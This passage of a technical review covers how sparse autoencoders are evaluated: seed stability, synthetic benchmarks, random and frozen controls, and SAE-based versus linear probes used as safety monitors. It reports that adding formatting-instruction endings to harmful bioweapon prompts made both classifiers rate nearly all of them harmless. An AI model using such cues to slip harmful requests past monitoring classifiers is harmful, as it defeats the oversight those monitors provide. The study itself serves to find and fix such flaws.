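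The fourth condition changed after the paper was accepted. While translating their proofs into the proof-checking language Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that the original condition was too weak. It required values to vary among all inputs that activate a given set of latents in one SAE, but the proof also needed them to vary among the subset of those inputs that activate a single set of latents in the other SAE. The stronger condition repairs the theorem. The Lean version covers the main parts of the argument, stated without probabilities.

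Nelson and colleagues used the theory to modify TopK SAEs. AbsTopK keeps the k values with the largest magnitudes, so latents can be negative. Their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, penalizes similar decoder vectors that are likely to be active together. A further version replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They trained all four types with 4,096 latents and k = 40. Overlap below is the number of matched latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either.

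| SAE | Error, Pythia-160M | Similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Similarity, DINOv2 | Overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Two TopK runs on Pythia-160M had an average decoder similarity of 0.81 and an overlap of 0.40, which means they agreed on about 23 of the 40 latents active in each run. With AbsTopK, they agreed on about 31.

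The results only partly support the theory. On Pythia-160M, most of the gain came from allowing negative values, and the penalty based on the theorem reduced agreement compared with AbsTopK alone. On DINOv2, the penalty increased overlap but lowered decoder similarity. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the worst agreement on both networks, though it was nearly perfectly stable on simple artificial data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimization, not the encoder's design, is now the main obstacle.

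The theorem also guarantees little for SAEs with this much error. The activations had length 1, so a squared error of 0.15 to 0.18 is far from the limit where the guarantee becomes tight.

On SAEBench, the four types had almost the same sparse probing accuracy, between 0.906 and 0.909. They differed more on SCR and TPP, but Chanin advises against using either to evaluate SAEs. That advice also applies to the SCR gains reported for aligned training.

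### Computing activations one input at a time

*Beyond SAEs* blames instability partly on the encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates all activations in one step, and these estimates determine how the decoder changes. If the estimates are poor, training pushes decoder vectors in the wrong directions. The paper's method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each batch, it does the following:

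1. It holds the decoder fixed and searches for the nonnegative activations that best reconstruct each input under an L1 penalty.
2. It keeps the same active latents but recomputes their values without the penalty, which undoes shrinkage.
3. It updates the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty when two latents that fire on the same input have very similar decoder vectors.

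The researchers compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on four networks (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, and the vision models CLIP and DINOv2), using three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds for each. They measured the similarity of matched decoder vectors and the correlation between the activations of matched latents. ConSDL averaged 0.84 on decoder similarity, which is 17.6% above the average of the other methods and 1.9% above the best of them. It averaged 0.78 on activation correlation, which is 35.9% above the average of the other methods and 13.3% above the best. ConSDL's main advantage is therefore in reproducing activations.

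Redundant latents can inflate similarity scores even under one-to-one matching, as the ConSDL ablations show. On CLIP, with 12,288 latents, a version of ConSDL without the last two safeguards (recomputed values and the similarity penalty) had a decoder similarity of 0.84 across seeds, but 9,270 of its latents duplicated others. If two runs both contain hundreds of copies of one direction, the copies pair up perfectly. The full method had a similarity of 0.78 and one duplicate.

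The researchers would have chosen the redundant version if they had judged by similarity alone, so they report agreement alongside the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicates. The safeguards also affected whether training worked. On Pythia-160M, the version without them had 9,767 dead latents and a similarity of 0.29, while the full method had no dead latents and a similarity of 0.81.

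On artificial data with known features, agreement across seeds also correlated strongly with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for decoder vectors and 0.99 for activations across methods and settings. This supports using agreement as a proxy for accuracy when the true features are unknown, provided that real activations resemble the artificial ones. The runs in those tests started from different seeds, so the tests don't show whether the correlation holds for methods that give every run the same starting decoder.

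The greater consistency did not reliably make latents better at detecting concepts. On 113 text classification tasks, a classifier using ConSDL's best five latents scored 0.78 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.80 for TopK on both (guessing gives 0.5). Searching for activations separately for each input also takes more computation than running an encoder. The researchers tested only networks whose activations have 768 entries, and they leave open whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters or for much larger dictionaries.

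## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Agreement between runs is only an indirect sign of accuracy, because two SAEs can agree on the wrong latents. Researchers can measure accuracy directly by building activations from features they chose. They can also run a control in which there should be little to find, such as an SAE with random parts or a language model with random weights, and check whether the usual scores drop.

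### Recovering planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. Every feature was equally common in one dataset, while in the other a few were common and most were rare, which is closer to language.

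TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features in the first dataset and 43% in the second. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost nothing in the first and 7 to 9% in the second. All four types explained a similar share of the variance, so reconstruction quality would not have shown that TopK SAEs recovered the most features. In the second dataset, every type found only relatively common features.

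The abstract of the paper's February 2026 version reported that SAEs recover 9% of true features while explaining 71% of the variance, and concluded that they fail at their core task. That version tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU in its main text and left TopK and Matryoshka to an appendix, which called TopK's near-perfect score surprising. The November 2026 revision compares all four types together and reports that TopK recovers features best. It also adds significance tests, results on a second synthetic benchmark and a checklist for people proposing new SAE types. The revised claim fits the evidence better. If one type can recover 99.9% of the features, the data contain enough information to identify them, and the other types' failure comes from how they train.

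The test is also hard because its data are so crowded. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1, the directions are random, and we estimate each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. The other active features add noise of about 0.44 to each estimate. Of the 3,180 absent features, about 40 would look stronger than 1 by chance, twice the number actually present. Less crowded data are easier. In the smaller synthetic model of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 100 features in 32 dimensions, SAEs found most of the features in nearly every run. The 9% recovery rate therefore applies to certain SAE types on very crowded data, and we can't assume it holds for a language model whose degree of crowding is unknown.

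### A larger synthetic benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues' features occurred independently of one another, which is unrealistic. They argued that more realistic data were unlikely to help, since SAEs already failed in the simple case. SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mentioned earlier, includes correlations and hierarchies. It generates each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for each of 16,384 features, with mild correlations between the numbers, and turns a feature on if its number passes a threshold. The most common features are on for 40% of inputs and the rarest for 0.05%.
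2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A child feature can be on only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings exclude one another.
3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5, and makes a child stronger when its parent is strong.
4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results, plus a constant vector, to get an activation with 768 entries.

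In SynthSAEBench, 34 features are on at once on average, and a feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would produce the same similarity. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, it would be about 0.36. If we repeat the dot-product calculation with SynthSAEBench's numbers, an absent feature would almost never look as strong as a typical present one.

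The benchmark's standard SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, which makes hedging likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch deliberately because, they argue, SAEs for language models are always narrower than the model's own set of features. They trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Besides reconstruction, they measured the average similarity between decoder vectors and true features after one-to-one matching, and the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its closest feature.

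Matryoshka SAEs came first on both measures despite reconstructing poorly, as they had on many of the tests in SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but did badly on both measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored in between and were almost indistinguishable at an L0 of 20 to 25. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features and the depth of the hierarchy. When they made feature strengths vary much more, the ranking changed and the old L1 SAE matched the true directions best, for reasons they don't know.

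Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the benchmark to test the effect of overlap between feature directions, which they increased by putting the same features into fewer dimensions, from 1,536 down to 256. As the overlap grew, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but matched the true features less well, while the other types explained less variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, which apparently lets them use accidental overlaps to fill in what the reconstruction is missing. A researcher with only a language model to study could not have measured the match to the true features, and would have taken the higher explained variance as a sign of a better SAE.

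Matryoshka SAEs, the best detectors among the SAEs tested, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the same activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison favors the classifiers, because they were trained with labels and the researchers tuned a cutoff for each one, whereas a latent counted as firing at any value above zero. When an SAE does badly on a language model, one possible explanation is that the model's concepts are not single directions. That cannot explain the SAEs' errors here, because every feature in SynthSAEBench is a single direction by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, meaning that an SAE type that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model. This inference holds only if real activations are no easier than synthetic ones, and the researchers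 acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap.

### Dead latents at low L0

On SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 15, BatchTopK SAEs had many dead latents and Matryoshka SAEs had far more, although both used AuxK. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, but so rarely that they counted as dead under the window used in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that the SAEs had converged to poor solutions.

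Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced part of the Matryoshka problem to AuxK, which trains dead latents on the error left by the whole dictionary. A latent among the first 128 also has to work without the rest of the dictionary, and the error at that stage is far larger, so AuxK gives it the wrong training signal. They gave each nested part its own auxiliary loss, based on that part's error. This reduced the number of dead latents without eliminating them, and improved the match to the true features, mostly at low L0.

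Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead latents, and L1 SAEs had none when the penalty rose gradually at the start of training. The remaining drop in Matryoshka quality at low L0 seems to come from dead latents, not from nesting itself. Researchers who compared SAE types only at an L0 of 15, with the standard AuxK, could therefore mistake a training problem for a flaw in the design.

### Two rankings on one benchmark

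Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench too, with the settings from their own synthetic test. Their recovery score is the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned one:

| SAE type | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
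| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK scored highest again, this time on data with correlations and a hierarchy, so its success in the first test was probably not due only to the simplicity of the data. All the scores were above the roughly 0.15 that random directions would get. They were also much higher than a 9% recovery rate might suggest, although the two measures are different.

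Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first in the benchmark's own paper. The two teams used different scores, one based on nearest neighbours and the other on one-to-one matching, and different Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest nested part held 128 of 4,096 latents, while in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test it held half the dictionary, a much weaker form of nesting. Their values of k, 20 and 100, also fall on either side of the true L0 of 34. The benchmark's paper did not test plain TopK, so nobody has compared TopK with a well-tuned Matryoshka SAE under the same conditions.

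Knowing the right answer therefore doesn't settle which SAE type is best, but it rules out some explanations that would remain open on a language model. In this case, it rules out a difference in the data.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

For a real language model, which comes with no list of true features, Korznikov and colleagues crippled the SAE on purpose. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three controls:

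- In the frozen-decoder control, the decoder vectors keep their random starting directions and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the soft-frozen control, decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- In the frozen-encoder control, the encoder vectors stay random and the decoder learns.

If a control scores as well as a trained SAE, the reasoning goes, the score can't be evidence that training discovered the model's features.

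In the automated interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE and then judged, from each description alone, which of 100 passages activated that latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. With BatchTopK, the soft-frozen control averaged 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90. Some of the controls' latents had descriptions like "words expressing kindness", which seem as abstract as the descriptions people cite as successes. The frozen-encoder control did far worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

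The other tests come from SAEBench. They are sparse probing, with one latent or five, and RAVEL, which the paper calls causal editing. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
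| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the controls match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The controls' probing figure matches the frozen decoder's score, and their editing figure matches the soft-frozen decoder's. No single control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does much worse on probing with five latents.

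The frozen decoder's directions in this table were drawn at random with the same covariance as the real activations, so they lean toward the directions in which the data vary most. When the directions were drawn evenly from all directions, the frozen decoder explained only 0.430 of the variance. The score of a random control therefore depends on the distribution it is drawn from.

How large the gaps look also depends on the baseline. Guessing scores 0.5 in probing, so with one latent the trained SAE is 0.22 above chance and the soft-frozen control is 0.16 above. With five latents, the margins are 0.35 and 0.22. Causal editing averages two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail the first test and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. The frozen decoder scores 0.554, so its gain over that baseline is only about a quarter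 of the trained SAE's.

The editing test doesn't work elsewhere. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and every control scored between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen JumpReLU control explained none of the variance, and its latents were useless for probing, with an accuracy of exactly 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. A tie between trained and frozen SAEs here means that the test didn't work for any of them at that layer.

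The significance tests in the November version also need careful reading. For BatchTopK on Llama 3 8B, they mark every control's loss of explained variance as significant, but not the drop in five-latent probing from 0.874 with the trained SAE to 0.779 with a frozen decoder, which is one of the larger gaps in the study. The lack of a significant difference is therefore not evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

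### What the controls can still learn

All of the "frozen" SAEs still learned something. In the frozen-decoder control, all the encoder weights still train, about 170 million of them with 73,728 latents and activations of 2,304 entries. The encoder determines when a latent fires. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire and how strongly, not on the decoder vectors. The part of the SAE that these two tests measure can therefore still learn, although it has to learn to work with a random decoder.

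The soft-frozen control can learn more still. A vector at the limit of its allowed movement has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to r. Training is free to choose u. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given feature, so u can be almost exactly the feature's direction, and d then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The nearest of 73,728 random vectors would have a similarity of only about 0.09. A latent that began there could reach 0.67.

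Korznikov and colleagues argue that such an SAE can't represent the model's features. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature being within reach of any decoder vector is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct for a vector pointing exactly along the feature, but a vector can point less exactly and still have learned a good deal about the feature's direction.

Several latents together can match a feature better than one. If five latents each partly align with the same feature and fire equally, their shared component adds up while their random components partly cancel, and their sum has a similarity of 0.86 with the feature. At an L0 of 160, the SAE has enough active latents to do this. Such combinations would help explain why the soft-frozen control did so well on causal editing, where a learned mask can select many latents at once. They would also fit the control's weaker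 gain from a second to a fifth latent in probing, since latents that share a feature add little to one another. Nobody has checked whether the soft-frozen SAEs work this way.

The movement allowed by soft-freezing greatly improved reconstruction. Starting from the same kind of random directions, a fully frozen decoder explained 0.430 of the variance, the soft-frozen one 0.785 and the trained one 0.852. Limited movement therefore produced 84% of the gain in explained variance that came from training the decoder.

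The choice of 0.8 came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, against 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder vectors had barely moved. At 10%, the vectors were still very similar to their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training, in which the SAE makes good use of nearly random directions and never finds new ones. But their similarity measurements cover only the first tenth of training, and Liu found that decoder vectors keep changing and converging across seeds long after reconstruction has levelled off. The observation is good evidence that reconstruction improves before the dictionary has learned much, but weak evidence about the finished dictionary.

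The frozen-encoder control is the closest to a true null for automated interpretability because its latents fire according to random directions. But the activations still come from a trained language model, in which similar contexts have similar activations. A random direction can pick out a cluster of similar contexts by chance, and 73,728 latents give many opportunities for this to happen. Korznikov and colleagues say this is probably why sparse probing, which searches the whole dictionary for the best latent, gives decent results for every control.

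These results mostly show a problem with the metrics. If a handicapped SAE scores 0.88 on interpretability, a score of 0.90 can't show whether an SAE has found the model's features. The February version nevertheless treated such scores as evidence against TopK. It dismissed TopK's success on synthetic data as an artifact because frozen TopK SAEs matched trained ones on real data, but that match was measured with the same scores the paper had just shown to be uninformative. The revised version makes better use of the experiment by advising researchers to train the controls with the same data and settings and to examine the gap on each metric separately. The paper also describes itself as a call for stricter evaluation and "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

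A later study, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), applied this kind of control to its own findings. It used an SAE to detect the changes that supervised fine-tuning makes in a language model, compared with the ordinary variation between training runs. When the researchers replaced the SAE with 32,768 random directions at the same sparsity, the fine-tuning was just as easy to detect. They decided not to call their result an "SAE signature" and noted that the random version needs less computation. They tried only one random dictionary.

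### Randomizing the language model

The controls above keep the language model and handicap the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs, with k = 32 and 64 latents per activation entry, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each:

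| Version | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before any training |
| Randomized, with embeddings | Every weight replaced by noise with the same mean and variance as its weight matrix |
| Randomized, without embeddings | The same, except for the weights that translate tokens to and from vectors |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but each token enters as fresh random numbers every time it occurs |

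The third version keeps the learned vector for each token but has random weights in the layers above. The noise control also removes the link between a token and its vector, so there should be nothing to describe.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE. A language model received passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from a latent's description, whether the marks were in the right places. Scores were similar for the trained model and the three versions with random weights, and all were well above the noise control. Explained variance and the similarity between activations and their reconstructions followed the same pattern. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues found it across model sizes, with ten times the training data on two of the models, and with dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the activation's dimension on Pythia-160M.

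The interpretability score was also insensitive to the SAE's quality. The researchers trained a deliberately poor SAE on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a dictionary only twice the size of the activation dimension and k = 4. It reconstructed activations much worse than the others, but its interpretability scores were about the same.

A random model's predictions are terrible whether or not an SAE is inserted, so prediction scores allow no comparison here. Researchers who want to use a randomized network as a null need measures that don't depend on the network predicting well.

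A measure that did separate the models was how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Take the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and let p be the share of its total activation that falls on each token in the vocabulary. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum p\,\log_2 p$$

The entropy of the words a latent fires on is 0 bits if it fires only on "small", and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight different words. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but in randomized models it stayed low. One latent from a randomized model fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, while one from the middle of a trained model fired on phrases about economic development.

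High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the noise control had the highest entropy. Its latents fired on many different tokens with no describable pattern. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model differed in that some of its latents combined high entropy with a good interpretability score. In the randomized versions, the more tokens a latent covered, the worse its description scored. An average over 100 latents hides this difference, because a description of a single word is easy to get right and counts as much as a description of a difficult concept.

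Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks yield describable latents. The first is that text is already sparse, with only a few of many possible things present at a time, and random layers preserve this sparsity. This is easiest to show for one layer without a nonlinearity. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and D holds the features' directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. Only the directions change, and the strengths stay the same, so an SAE can find the features in x or Wx.

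The second explanation is that random layers create sparse structure. To test it, the researchers passed sparse features in superposition, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, through a small random network with a ReLU. SAEs could represent the original superposed features with far fewer active latents than the original noise, but this difference mostly disappeared after the network. GloVe word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network. Both explanations therefore seem possible, and the study doesn't determine which one matters more in a transformer.

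An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* and suggested that SAEs may offer limited insight into what a model has learned. The current version attributes the problem to the metrics and states that the result does not imply that SAEs on real models fail to find meaningful features. That conclusion is safer, because a latent for "lat" on a random network correctly describes that network's activations, though it would be a mistake to attribute the latent to training. A researcher can guard against this mistake by checking how many different tokens a latent covers and by retraining the SAE with new seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues retrained SAEs this way on a randomized GPT-2, they found almost no stable latents.

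## Detecting concepts: sparse autoencoders against simple probes

One way to test whether SAEs are useful is to compare them with other methods at detecting something people have already labelled, such as harmful requests. The main competing method is the linear probe, which researchers have used to build safety monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists as one advantage that probes need little extra compute, since they reuse activations the model computes anyway, whereas the usual alternative is to have a second language model read the text.

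### How an SAE probe works

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An SAE probe does the same with a few latents:

1. Run each labelled example through the language model and the SAE's encoder.
2. Compare each latent's average value on positive and negative examples, and keep the latents with the largest differences.
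3. Fit a classifier, usually logistic regression, to the values of those latents.

Suppose latent 1 averages 2.0 on positive examples and 0.2 on negative ones, latent 2 averages 9.0 and 6.0, and latent 3 averages 0.5 and 0.4. If a one-latent probe selects the latent with the largest difference in averages, it will keep latent 2. But if latent 2 ranges from 0 to 20 in both groups, latent 1 may be the better detector. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, but they select latents this way because earlier work found that correcting for scale helps only when a probe has fewer than about 32 latents.

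SAE probes might outperform ordinary probes because ordinary probes overfit easily. Activations in Google's Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, and a linear probe trained on fewer examples than that can almost always fit every label, including the wrong ones. Penalizing large weights reduces the problem but does not remove it. A probe on 16 SAE latents has much less freedom to overfit, and if the latents are real concepts, it should rely on the relevant one rather than on chance patterns in the training data. That would help most when data are scarce, labels are noisy or the test examples differ from the training examples.

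An SAE's latents can't contain any information that the activation doesn't, and the reconstruction error shows that they contain less.

SAEs had a slight edge in an early test at Anthropic. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about bioweapons. On synthetic prompts, classifiers trained on SAE latents did about as well as those trained on raw activations or slightly better. They did slightly worse on prompts written by people. On prompts translated into other languages or encodings such as base64, the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The SAE in that comparison was trained on data that was 90% biology. The team described the work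 as preliminary, and it covered a single topic.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025). They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one statement follows from another.

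The probes used Gemma 2 9B's activations at layer 20, on the last token of each prompt. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, with ten settings for each. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

Probes worked better with SAEs that had a higher L0, and dictionary size hardly mattered. The researchers therefore used the SAE with the highest L0 at each dictionary size, which gave SAE probes a good chance of performing well.

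Their main test, which they call the "quiver of arrows", measures whether a researcher who already has the baselines would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure.

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who has only the baselines gets a test score of 0.89, but one who also has the SAE probe chooses it for its higher validation score and gets 0.87. Choosing between the probes by test score would hide such mistakes and count lucky SAE wins as real improvements.

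This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression for noisy labels and shifted test examples.

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probes chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
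| Imbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe worse on average |
| Shifted test examples | 8 datasets, with changes such as translation | SAE probe often worse |

With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favor of SAE probes. At the smallest sizes, the scarce-data result therefore mostly shows the effect of using an SAE probe by default. But SAE probes also had lower average test AUCs in a direct comparison, so the tie-breaking rule does not explain the negative result. The researchers repeated every condition except shifted examples on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs and got the same outcome.

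### Why the researchers changed their minds

A few months earlier, the same researchers had been more favorable to SAE probes in a forum post covering just over 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of comparisons across datasets and training sizes, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of labels flipped, they won on about 40% of datasets. The researchers concluded that SAE probes belonged in a practitioner's toolkit.

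SAE probes' 27% win rate is useful only if one can predict which cases they will win. The post had also noted that their largest wins and largest losses both came when data were scarcest. The quiver test accounts for both problems by using validation data to choose the probe and averaging the gains and losses.

The reversal on noisy labels is harder to explain, because logistic regression was the baseline both times. The post used 100 latents from an SAE with 1 million, while the paper used 128 latents from an SAE with 16,000 and tested more datasets. It is unclear how much each change mattered.

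One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text, with an AUC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French text because it did not fire on the French translation at all. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the latents in three failing probes by how relevant their descriptions were, and removed the least relevant ones. This raised AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the tasks, far less than the distribution shift had lowered it. The probes failed mostly because good latents did not generalize, rather than because the probes included irrelevant ones.

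Anthropic's better results on translated prompts don't necessarily conflict with this, because an SAE's coverage of other languages depends on its training text, and Anthropic's classifiers used the whole prompt instead of the last token.

### Using the whole prompt

Evidence of a harmful request may appear in the middle of a prompt, where a last-token probe could miss it. Anthropic's classifiers used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value across all tokens. If a latent for dangerous pathogens has values of 0, 6 and 0 on three tokens, its pooled value is 6, while its last-token value is 0. Max-pooling suits latents because a high value usually means that a particular concept is present, but it suits raw activations poorly because each entry mixes many concepts.

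Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a way to use the whole prompt too, an attention-pooled probe:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v) \qquad\qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

Here x_t is the activation on token t. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, v determines what the probe detects, and both are learned in training. Adding this baseline reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7%. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so each difference comes from only a few datasets.

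Pooling also complicates other positive results. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary ones, but their ordinary probes used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because the studies also used different classifiers and selected latents differently.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, got more favorable results for SAEs in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used activations from ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat ordinary last-token probes, but they did worse on sentiment when there was little training data. Tillman and Mossing think the last token already carries most of the signal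 for sentiment, so pooling mainly adds noise.

Prompted probing did better overall than SAE probes. It adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and then probes the last token. It needed fewer labelled examples and held up better on new kinds of text, while SAE probes generalized worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests. However, prompted probing requires the model to process the text again, so Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when there is no computing power to spare during monitoring. Their ordinary probes did not include attention pooling, the baseline that removed most of the SAE advantage in the larger study.

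They also found that pooling the encoder's values before the sparsity rule zeroed most of them worked just as well, which suggests that the gain did not come from sparsity. It may come from pooling along many fixed directions instead. A control with random directions would show how much it matters that an SAE learned the directions.

### Finding faults in the data

A probe can score well for the wrong reason, and the readable descriptions of SAE latents can help reveal this. In one of the 113 datasets, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a passage. A single latent scored 0.82 but fired mostly on periods and other punctuation. The AI-written passages tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space.

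The researchers first treated this as a success for SAEs, then checked whether an ordinary probe could have found the same fault. They ran their logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were again mostly on punctuation.

They went through the same sequence with CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and in many of those cases the latent seemed to be right. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences, so finding them did not require an SAE.

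But the SAE did have an advantage on CoLA. On the examples that the language models flagged as mislabelled, the single latent was the most accurate, a probe with 128 latents came second, and logistic regression was well behind. We would expect this if a single latent is too simple to learn the errors in the labels. However, the result depends on the language models' votes being correct, and the SAE happened to have a suitable latent for this task. There was no such benefit on average in the test with randomly flipped labels.

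Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had found a fault with more serious consequences in their bioweapon data. Both of their classifiers had learned to treat instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, as a sign that a prompt was harmless. They discovered this from an SAE latent and wrote three prompt endings that activated it. Adding these endings to 300 harmful prompts made both classifiers judge nearly all of them harmless. Endings based on the most heavily weighted entries of the raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective.

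This comparison may give the SAE too much credit. Single entries of an activation are a weak baseline because they respond to many unrelated things. The later method of running the whole probe over general text might have found the formatting cue too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a probe gives only one overall direction, while an SAE can separate several cues and show how much each contributes.

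### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

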